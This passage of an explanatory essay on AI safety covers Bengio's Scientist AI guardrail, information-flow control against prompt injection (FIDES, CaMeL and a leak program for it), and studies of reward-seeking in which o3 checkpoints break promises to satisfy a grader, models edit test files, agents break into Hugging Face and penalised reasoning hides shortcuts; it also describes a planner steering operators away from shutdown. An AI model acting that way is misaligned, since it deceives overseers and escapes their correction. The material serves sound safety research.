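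The formal definition of consequence invariance excludes this using symmetry. It considers rearrangements of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and exchange only futures that were equally likely under the initial beliefs. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such rearrangement, it treats a predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way. In the example, one such rearrangement swaps up and down around zero. A predictor with the same symmetry that pushes the number up at −5 must push it down at 5, so it can't pull the number towards 10 from every starting point.

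The predictor can still pull the number towards 0, because that policy looks the same after the swap. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has. They prove that the Bayesian posterior satisfies the condition, but a predictor partway through training almost certainly won't, so they impose the condition on the training process. They say the condition is hard to check from a system's behavior, and they leave its exact relation to the plain-language rule for future work.

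### The guardrail and the bound

Consequence invariance removes a reason for training to produce a manipulative predictor. Training could still produce one by accident, so the design adds a guardrail. The designers name a harmful event, and before the scaffold releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of that event if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if, by these estimates, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. For example, an increase in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the log-odds by 0.69.

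The guardrail relies on the same predictor it is meant to check, so the danger is a predictor that underestimates harm in the right places. The central theorem limits how likely training is to produce one. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm above a chosen limit, as judged by the Bayesian posterior. The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss and uses two quantities:

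- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R, because training can raise the dangerous share within each band to at most C × R, and an average over the bands can't exceed that. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

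The theorem's assurance therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues restrict the theorem to harms that need many coordinated mistakes or very large ones. In their example, the predictor screens messages from a mental-health chatbot, which could seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each. If 1 percent of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. As for C, no training signal points towards the dangerous predictors, so training could favor them only through an accidental correlation with something it does measure.

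### Testing the premises

Bengio and colleagues call the chatbot figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the argument that R is tiny depends heavily on something like it. In the lending example, 25 proxies that duplicated one another were no more useful than one, and errors can be correlated too. Suppose 1 percent of predictors have the same blind spot, such as underrating slow emotional manipulation, and it causes all 10,000 mistakes. Then R is at least 1 percent, and the theorem can't give a better guarantee than that. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the rarity can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalizes.

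Their best reply is that the training objective must give substantial weight to questions about harm. A broad blind spot would then raise the loss, and further training should remove it. They also offer a simpler result that doesn't need C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is safe if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. That condition is a separate assumption, and it may not hold. For example, a guardrail that blocks any increase of 0.1 in the log-odds of harm would allow a hundred releases that each add 0.09, which would multiply the odds by about 8,000 if the increases add up.

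Neither R nor C can be computed in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors in narrow loss bands, which could show that R is not small but could not prove that it is. The guardrail also measures harm relative to silence, on the assumption that silence is the safe choice. Silence may not be safe for the shutdown forecaster, since withholding a warning could leave a dangerous agent running.

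The data raise a different problem. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but have no finished algorithm for it. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the records would be communication acts, so the predictor would rarely see a confirmed fact of the kind that users ask about. It might then treat the question of whether a claim is true as the question of whether careful sources would agree with it, and on most of the data the two questions have the same answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that a real fact explains many different records and so compresses the data better than a collection of opinions does, but they treat this as a premise that experiments need to confirm. They also concede that they only partly solve the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, because a network could hold beliefs that never appear in its written explanations.

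Outside critics have broader doubts about the approach. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which predates the formal argument, says the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as agents. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports the objection that frontier AI is advancing so quickly that the Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.

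### Putting the predictor inside an agent

Most customers want systems that act, and Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how the predictor could be used in one. The scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch would fix the flaw or interrupt an essential service, and explicit rules decide whether the action goes ahead. According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes that the predictor can become a capable agent while keeping its safety guarantees, but the formal argument covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of such agents to later work.

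In the shutdown example, suppose a planner has the goal of keeping the agent running and controls which forecast the operators see. For each value of q it could release, the planner gets the probability of a shutdown from the predictor, which correctly returns 0.1 + 0.8q. The planner then releases 0. The predictor gained nothing from its answers, but the whole system has made its operators less likely to shut the agent down. A designer who checks only the predictor for incentives would miss this, as would one who examined only the part of a Q-learning system that picks actions.

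A guardrail could stop the planner if the designers had listed misleading the operators as a harm, but the list has to withstand a planner searching for gaps in it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a related failure, in which a planner picks the action predicted to show the largest number of happy people on camera and ends up with people who only look happy. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand such pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

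Search also weakens the argument that dangerous errors are rare. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves only one harmful plan in 10,000, and its errors are scattered at random. A planner that tries 50,000 harmful plans will find, on average, five that pass. The theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors line up, but a planner can find scattered errors by searching.

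## Enforcing the separation as a rule about information flow

The planner in the last example could mislead the operators because the predictor's answers reached it. Computer security offers a way to cut that connection. A designer labels the data she wants to restrict, tracks the labels as programs process the data, and proves that labeled data can't affect certain outputs. The proof holds whatever the system's goals are, even if breaking the rule would help it achieve them.

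### Noninterference

The standard property is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). According to SRI, the research institute where they developed the theory, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if none of the first part's actions can influence what the second later observes.

*Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes the usual test for whether a program leaks secrets. A program passes if changing its secret inputs, with the public inputs held fixed, never changes its public outputs. The program may read the secrets and calculate with them, as long as the results stay secret. Ordinary access control is cruder because it restricts who may open a file but not what a program does with the contents.

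Suppose the secret variable `shutdown` is 1 if the operators will switch an agent off today and 0 otherwise, while `plan` is public. An explicit flow copies the secret directly:

```
plan := shutdown
```

An implicit flow gets the same result through the program's control structure:

```
plan := 0
if shutdown = 1 then plan := 1
```

No line copies the secret, but `plan` always ends up equal to it. A monitor that watches the program run can block the second assignment when `shutdown` is 1. When `shutdown` is 0, that assignment never runs, so there is nothing to block. Anyone who reads `plan` then learns that no shutdown is coming. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that confidentiality depends on all the paths a program could take, so watching one run can't establish it.

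A checker that reads the program before it runs can treat everything inside the `if` as depending on `shutdown` and reject the program. A run-time monitor is equally safe only if it keeps the secret label on everything the program does after the `if`. Labels then only become more restrictive, a problem known as label creep, until the program can hardly produce any public output.

### Covert channels

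In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to confine a program so that it can't pass on information. This is hard because of covert channels, which carry information through mechanisms meant for something else. A program can leak a secret through how long it takes, whether it finishes, how much disk space it fills or how much power it draws. It can also change the odds of a random output, which someone can detect by running the program many times.

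A proof of noninterference covers only the channels its model includes. If a forecaster takes longer when a shutdown is likely, and the planner has access to a clock, the delay may reveal the likely shutdown to the planner even though every labeled variable is secure.

Labels do better against information hidden in an ordinary message. In the MONA loan experiment, a model hid applicants' nationality in rewritten text that a monitor had approved. A label would have stayed attached to the text, however innocent the wording looked, because the model that wrote it had seen the nationality.

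### A forecaster and a planner

Suppose an agent has two parts. A forecaster reads the operators' messages and predicts when they will switch the agent off. A planner chooses the agent's actions, and the designer doesn't want those actions to depend on the shutdown. If X is the time of the shutdown, the forecast depends on X and so carries X's label. Under noninterference, the planner can't receive the forecast, even in rounded form.

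The forecast can still go to the operators, and a separate routine can use it to save the agent's work before a shutdown. The designer has to hide the routine's timing and saved files from the planner, which could otherwise infer the forecast from them. The shutdown switch can stop the planner from outside, whether or not the planner decides to obey.

A rule can also block information flowing in the other direction, so that the planner's outputs don't reach the program that controls the switch. The operators must still see those outputs, because they have to read the agent's work.

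If the planner needs the forecast, the designer must use declassification, the deliberate and limited release of restricted information. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, call this an "escape hatch" and give the example of publishing a company's average salary. Under their rule, a program may reveal only the values of expressions its programmer has marked for release.

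A program could overwrite every salary in its memory with one employee's salary and then release the average. The instruction that releases the average is unchanged, but it now reveals that employee's pay. Sabelfeld and Myers' rule rejects this program. One way to enforce the rule is to forbid a program from changing any variable that it will later use in a release.

With declassification, the designer has to trust the release, including what it calculates, who can request it and how often, instead of trusting the planner to ignore the forecaster's data.

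### How much a release reveals

A release with k possible values reveals at most log2(k) bits. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most 1 bit, and a forecast rounded to the nearest 10 percent has 11 possible values, so it reveals at most about 3.5 bits.

Information accumulates over repeated releases. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 (2^10) cases. If the planner may query whether the shutdown will come before a time it chooses, each answer can halve the period in which the shutdown could fall. Ten answers can then narrow a whole day to about 84 seconds.

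Sabelfeld and Myers describe the same attack on an electronic wallet. A shop's program is allowed to learn whether the wallet contains enough for a purchase. It can work out the balance by trying one chosen price after another. *Agent libOS* (2026) limits this repetition by making each release valid only once, for one exact message and recipient.

The average number of bits leaked can also be a misleading measure. Suppose a secret has 1,024 equally likely values. One program always reveals 5 of its 10 bits, which leaves an attacker a 1 in 32 chance of guessing it. Another reveals the whole secret half the time and nothing otherwise. It also leaks 5 bits on average, but the attacker now guesses correctly about half the time. Smith therefore proposes measuring leakage by the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try.

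Neither measure shows how much a release will steer a decision. In the original lending example, X has only two values, so a single bit stating whether an applicant's forecast is above the break-even point reveals X completely and lets the lender recover the full 0.25 per applicant. Likewise, a one-bit answer to "Will they switch me off today?" could be enough for a planner to start resisting. A designer should therefore calculate the release's value of information as well as its size in bits.

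### How this differs from non-response

A program satisfies noninterference if changing a given input never changes its output, whatever fixed values the other inputs have. The test for non-response differs because it lets a change in X spread to the other inputs. A response incentive concerns every optimal policy in a causal graph, whereas noninterference is a property of one program.

A system can pass either test and fail the other. The university's model never receives an applicant's race, so it satisfies noninterference, but it still responds to race through the applicant's high school. The insurer that subtracts X from a car's redness fails noninterference, because its prediction changes if only the recorded value of X changes. But its prediction stays the same if X changes in the world.

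In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean similarly distinguishes information flow from information sharing, and warns that treating causal factors properly is "very tricky". Labels record where data came from, so they miss redundant encodings. If the lender labels the group column as restricted but treats district as public, it can prove noninterference and still use district as a proxy for group.

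Noninterference has a practical advantage, though, because a checker needs the program and its labels but no causal model of how people choose schools or cars.

### Looking for a proxy inside the program

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues also try to catch proxies in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017). They want a system to "simulate ignorance" of a protected fact by not using the fact or its proxies, even if it could infer them. A violation, which they call "proxy use", occurs when an intermediate computation is strongly associated with the protected fact and influences the output.

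The paper illustrates proxy use with a retailer that chooses which customers get baby advertisements. The retailer might base this choice on a customer's pregnancy status, which it either reads from pharmacy records or infers from purchases such as prenatal vitamins and unscented lotion. Both count as proxy use. So does a disguised version, in which the retailer also sends the advertisements to customers who aren't pregnant and never look at advertisements. These extra recipients hide the link between pregnancy and who gets the advertisements, but the retailer's program still infers pregnancy in one of its steps. Selecting customers by a mix of purchases unrelated to pregnancy does not count as proxy use, even if the retailer could have used its data to infer pregnancy.

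To count as a proxy, the intermediate result must predict the protected fact, and the fact must predict the result. Otherwise a customer's whole purchase history would be a proxy, and almost every model would fail the test. Datta and colleagues measure this association from 0 for independence to 1 for a perfect proxy. They measure influence by replacing the intermediate result with another person's, chosen at random, and checking how often the output changes.

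The lender's 101 weak features show why it helps to look inside the program. A feature that matches X 60 percent of the time has an association of only about 0.015, so a check of individual columns would probably not flag it. But the majority vote of the features matches X about 98 percent of the time and has an association of about 0.75. If the program calculates that vote as a step and bases its lending decisions on it, the method can detect the vote. Replacing an applicant's vote with another applicant's would change half the decisions.

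Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of use based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements, such as counting any explicit use and finding no use when the inputs are independent of the protected fact. This is because a program can infer a fact and then cancel it out, so that it behaves exactly like a program that never inferred it. Their definition therefore depends on the program's code, and it can classify two programs differently even if they always give the same outputs for the same inputs.

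The method works for the decision trees, random forests and linear models it was tested on, whose steps a checker can list. A person then judges whether each use of a proxy is acceptable, and the method repairs the uses that aren't. Income, for example, may be a fair basis for a loan even if it is a proxy. A large neural network has no comparable list of steps, and it can spread a proxy over many numbers. The method also assumes that the company running the program isn't trying to evade it.

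### Agents that read untrusted text

Developers now apply these ideas to language-model agents, mainly to stop prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them. The restricted variable is the untrusted text, which the agent should use to answer questions but not to choose its actions.

The same methods work here with a label for trustworthiness. The counterpart of declassification is endorsement, which lets selected untrusted data count as trusted.

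Most of these systems build on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text, which is read instead by a quarantined model that has no tools. Costa, Köpf and colleagues use this design in FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the privileged model only the variable's name.

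Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner uses the quarantined model to check for a request and accepts only yes or no as an answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the meeting's details in another variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner reading it. A malicious email can create a false appointment, but it can influence the planner only through the one-bit answer. Costa and colleagues left this restriction on answers out of their benchmark runs because most of the tasks didn't need it.

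Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planned attacks. Against an ordinary planner running GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded without the policies that enforce its labels and none succeeded with them, after Costa and colleagues discounted cases they considered harmless or wrongly scored. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

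| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary planner with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables recovered much of the usefulness that the policies had removed, except in travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

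FIDES tracks direct flows of data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's sequence of actions, so it doesn't guarantee noninterference. Costa and colleagues say that noninterference would be too restrictive, because after reading anything secret the agent could hardly use any tool with public effects, which is another instance of label creep.

### CaMeL and a proof that covers whole agents

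In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before the system reads any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how an interpreter then runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. An injected instruction can change the value of a variable but can't control the privileged model.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter mishandles some implicit flows. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a customer's secret balance is above a threshold. A program like this one can tell him:

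```
rich := true
tmp := true
if balance > threshold then tmp := false
if tmp then rich := false
if rich then send_email(attacker)
```

When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would change `rich`. CaMeL labels only the assignments that the program carries out, so `rich` stays public and the email goes out. Another leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop, which lies outside the part that tracks labels. The policy's decision to block an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

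Garby and colleagues built a small programming language in which every value carries a label. In a computer-checked proof, they established noninterference for every program that doesn't use endorsement, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. Because model outputs are random, the proof compares the probabilities of outputs. It doesn't rule out information leaking through whether a program finishes. Endorsement can weaken the protection against untrusted data, but they proved that it can't expose secrets.

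Their agent, Randori, tests its plan in an artificial environment until the code works and only then runs the code on real data. They compared Randori with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, using GPT-5.2. Some of the CaMeL runs under attack didn't finish.

| | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
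| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |

Writing the plan first seems to provide most of the protection, since CaMeL resisted nearly every attack even without its policies. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that the plan would never include. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about what the policies add, and it doesn't test attacks that exploit the leaks above.

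Estimates differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but in Garby and colleagues' reruns, enforcement nearly halved performance. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. Costa and colleagues count 44 percent of the banking tasks as requiring the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, compared with 5 percent of the office tasks.

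Both attacks that succeeded against Randori involved the same task, in which the user tells the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what its user asked, and a rule about sources can prevent the theft only by stopping the agent from acting on the file at all. When Garby and colleagues disabled endorsement, the attack failed, but the number of tasks Randori completed fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

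### Later systems and what they leave open

Later systems try to make enforcement less disruptive or extend it to new settings. *APPA* (2026) helps an agent recover from a blocked action instead of abandoning the task. Agents using it completed 64.2 to 91 percent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL's design to groups of agents, and *SPA* (2026) covers agents that keep information from one request to the next.

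*SPA* also points out that when a system has a separate policy for each tool, its guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete. *Agent libOS* doesn't require a trusted plan, so it doesn't claim to stop untrusted text from redirecting the agent. It checks what the agent may do and where its data may go, but acknowledges that these checks fall short of noninterference.

None of these systems guarantees a good answer. If an email contains an instruction to write an empty summary, the quarantined model may follow it, leaving the user with an empty summary even though the planner never received the instruction.

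### Why the guarantee stops at the edge of a network

These proofs apply to the program that connects the models, which is short and lets a checker follow every route from one model to another. The proof can treat each model as a black box, even a hostile one. Garby and colleagues assume nothing about the code a model might produce, because all its output carries the labels of everything the model has read.

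A language model has no such routes to close. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that the model processes its context as one stream of tokens, which may mix several sources. *GIF* (2026) adds that any token may weakly affect any later one, so a strict analysis must give the whole output the labels of the whole input. The paper proposes measuring the flow instead, by slightly changing the numbers that represent a passage and seeing how much the output probabilities change. This can show that a passage has little influence in a particular case, but doesn't prove that the influence is zero for every input.

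The designer of the shutdown forecaster should therefore use separate networks for forecasting and planning, connected by a program she can check. She also has to control what the planner learns in training, because noninterference compares two runs of the planner with the same weights. If developers trained the planner on records of past shutdowns, its weights may already encode when shutdowns tend to happen, and the proof of noninterference would still hold.

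## Whether training turns knowledge into a motive

Rules about information flow can keep a forecaster's answers from reaching a planner, but they can't separate knowledge from goals within a single network. The remaining case is a single model that has a piece of information and would earn more reward by using it.

In most research on this case, X is what the grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training, for example by running tests on its code. Language models learn about graders from their training text, so excluding the subject is hardly practical. A designer may even want the model to have this knowledge, since it helps the model predict whether code will pass, but she doesn't want the model to write code to satisfy the grader rather than the user.

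### Whether optimization recruits every useful belief

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If a belief helps some attempts score better, training makes the model more likely to use that belief, whatever the designer intended.

The lending example shows how fast this can happen. A policy that uses X earns 0.35 per applicant, and the best policy without it earns 0.10. Suppose a language model screens applicants in batches and at first uses X in 1 percent of them. Suppose also that each round of training makes each policy more common in proportion to its profit. The odds that the model uses X then grow by a factor of 3.5 per round, and after five rounds it uses X in 84 percent of batches.

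The main counter-argument comes from the same calculation. If the model never takes X into account, no attempt earns the higher profit, and the share stays at zero however well the model knows X. The probing experiments similarly showed that a network can contain information it doesn't use. Using a belief also earns no extra reward if a simpler habit already earns the full reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) credits the researcher Alex Turner with the related point that a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process, or even having a concept of reward.

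Current language models reason in words before they answer, and a model that has read about graders will probably think about the grader in some of its attempts. The remaining question is whether training favors those attempts over ones that earn the same reward through habit.

### Aiming at the grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward-hacking, in which a model earns high reward through actions its designers didn't intend.

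Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses two examples to distinguish reward-hacking from reward-seeking. An agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles to collect points. It was reward-hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward model. A second model notices that it could cheat on a coding task by writing in the answers the tests expect, decides that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the task properly. That model is reward-seeking, even though its code is what the designers wanted.

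So evidence that a model cheats doesn't show whether training turned its knowledge into a motive. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models in four games with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to. They could have found the loopholes by trial and error, as the boat did.

Counting how often a model mentions its grader is also an unreliable measure of reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal this behavior, two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of runs but chose their final action to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent. In one run that Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of technical data revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

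### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about its grader and check whether its behavior changes accordingly. This is a test for non-response that changes the model's belief about X instead of X itself.

The researchers saw two problems with stating the grader's preference in the prompt. First, a model would probably not believe it, because the beliefs are false and often silly, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on one way of writing loops. Second, a capable model may recognize a test. When the researchers tried prompts, one model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, which makes a reward-seeking model look loyal to its users.

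Instead, the researchers trained the belief into the model. They used a language model to write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and blog posts, set in a world where the belief is true. They then trained the model under test on these documents the same way models learn from ordinary text. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show an AI acting on that knowledge, because the model might copy the behavior.

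Their first version, which described one party's preference at a time, failed. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what its grader likes might infer that users like the same thing, and do it for the users' sake.

The final method sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a style and users prefer its opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

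gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

The gap is positive when a model favors the style the grader prefers and negative when it favors the style users prefer. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice made the code better. The researchers usually calculated the gap in log-odds so that they could compare styles that started from different rates.

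To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favored the grader and training had moved that version towards users. That is plausible, but it means the method is better at detecting a change in one model than at ranking the parties it favors.

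### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a single reinforcement learning run of o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of four parties (grader, users, leadership and European law), three coding styles and both directions of belief.

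On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed much less. This comparison tests whether later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, in which case every gap should have grown.

They next replaced coding style with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

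| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40 | 24 |
| Late checkpoint | 87 | 9 |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and reasoned that the grader would run the tests and the tests would fail. It then made the promise and used the tool anyway. The pattern was similar in a second test, which tempts the model to falsify a report to regulators.

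The 87 percent is about how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting level, probably because both contain a lot about honesty. Because the documents affect honesty in general, only the difference between the two copies measures reward-seeking.

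This is the best evidence so far that training can turn knowledge into a motive. Both checkpoints learned from the same documents, but the one with more reinforcement learning acted on them far more. Højmark and colleagues summarize a different kind of evidence, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5. Using probes, Anthropic found that the model represents easy-to-cheat environments differently from hard-to-cheat ones, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic pushed the model's internal numbers away from its representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. The model was therefore using the representation, which probes alone couldn't have shown.

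### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, another safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version, using a grader's preference between two ways of building a list in Python. On short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

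The documents never mention editing test files, so a narrow trick wouldn't explain why these models also changed how they build lists. They seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders. The smaller effect in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that this model had taken up reward-seeking more slowly. The effect may also be smaller because the documents describe OpenAI's graders and leadership, and Kimi is not an OpenAI model.

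### How far the results extend

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87 percent figure is weak evidence of how often the released model would break a promise. The trend was clear on short programming tasks and in the promise test, but weaker and mixed on coding exercises done by an agent and on tasks that combined code with a moral dilemma. All of these results come from one training run.

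*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Olmo did not become more reward-seeking. The effect may depend on the amount or kind of training, or the documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to adjust the documents many times, and models that could state a planted belief often failed to recall it while working. The Olmo result makes Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking look too broad, though it may be right about the leading companies' models.

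Meinke's best example is an incident outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues that a general pursuit of high scores can explain the break-in, but a habit of repeating rewarded actions can't, because no training task had rewarded breaking into Hugging Face. The agents might also have generalized from smaller break-ins that had earned reward, and one incident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

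The experiments also leave open what kind of motive they detect. A model may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid retraining so it can pursue something else later. It would respond to beliefs about the grader in both cases. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists whether reward-seeking models are harder to align as an unsolved problem, and describes the second motive as the stronger reason to expect that they are. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds similar possible motives, such as wanting each single action to be reinforced, or wanting to be deployed regardless of reward.

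### Which traits spread in training

Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to a small model of reinforcement learning in which each answer has a fixed trait score:

change in the average trait = covariance of selection weight and trait

An answer's selection weight is the factor by which a round of training multiplies its probability, and the weights average 1. In the lending example, the trait is 1 for a batch in which the model uses X and 0 otherwise. In the first round, the batches that use X have a weight of about 3.4, which is their profit of 0.35 divided by the average profit of 0.1025. Their share rises from 1 to 3.4 percent, and this rise of 0.024 equals the covariance between the weight and the trait.

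The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the reward. Suppose a model checks its work more carefully in the attempts where it thinks about the grader, and the checking alone earns the higher score. Thinking about the grader still spreads, because it comes with the checking. Similarly, in the regression example, the feature Z gained weight only because it was correlated with the missing X. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports experiments in which rewards developed identically in several settings while the trait developed differently, so a designer can't tell from a rising reward curve which traits are spreading.

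Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

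A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a model can solve each kind of task either by a habit specific to it or by working out what the grader wants, and both earn the same reward. At first, the model thinks about the grader in one attempt in 1,000. Each success strengthens the strategy used by one unit. A habit helps only with its own kind of task, but skill at reading graders carries over to all of them. After one attempt at each of 100 kinds of task, each habit has gained about 1 unit and grader-reading about 0.1. With 10,000 kinds, each habit has still gained about 1 unit, but grader-reading has gained about 10.

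Thinking about the grader gains the advantage at around 1,000 kinds, the inverse of its starting share. If the model had started by thinking about the grader in one attempt in 10,000, the threshold would be around 10,000 kinds. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relation in a more careful toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out rare, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

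These models rely on the assumption that skill at reading graders transfers well between tasks, which still needs testing. Varied training tasks also favor every other general skill, including arithmetic, which transfers at least as well but isn't a motive.

If the prediction is right, though, it undermines the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, which is to vary the training until that lesson stops earning reward. In a well-known example, an agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there, and moving the coin could correct this. A reward-seeking agent would follow the coin wherever it went, because the coin earns reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that training can't penalize this strategy as long as the agent predicts the grader correctly. More varied training would remove the narrow habits that compete with reward-seeking.

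### A penalty that fell on the words

A developer who finds reward-seeking in a model's written reasoning might want to penalize it there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident when a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words related to cheating became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly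 constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

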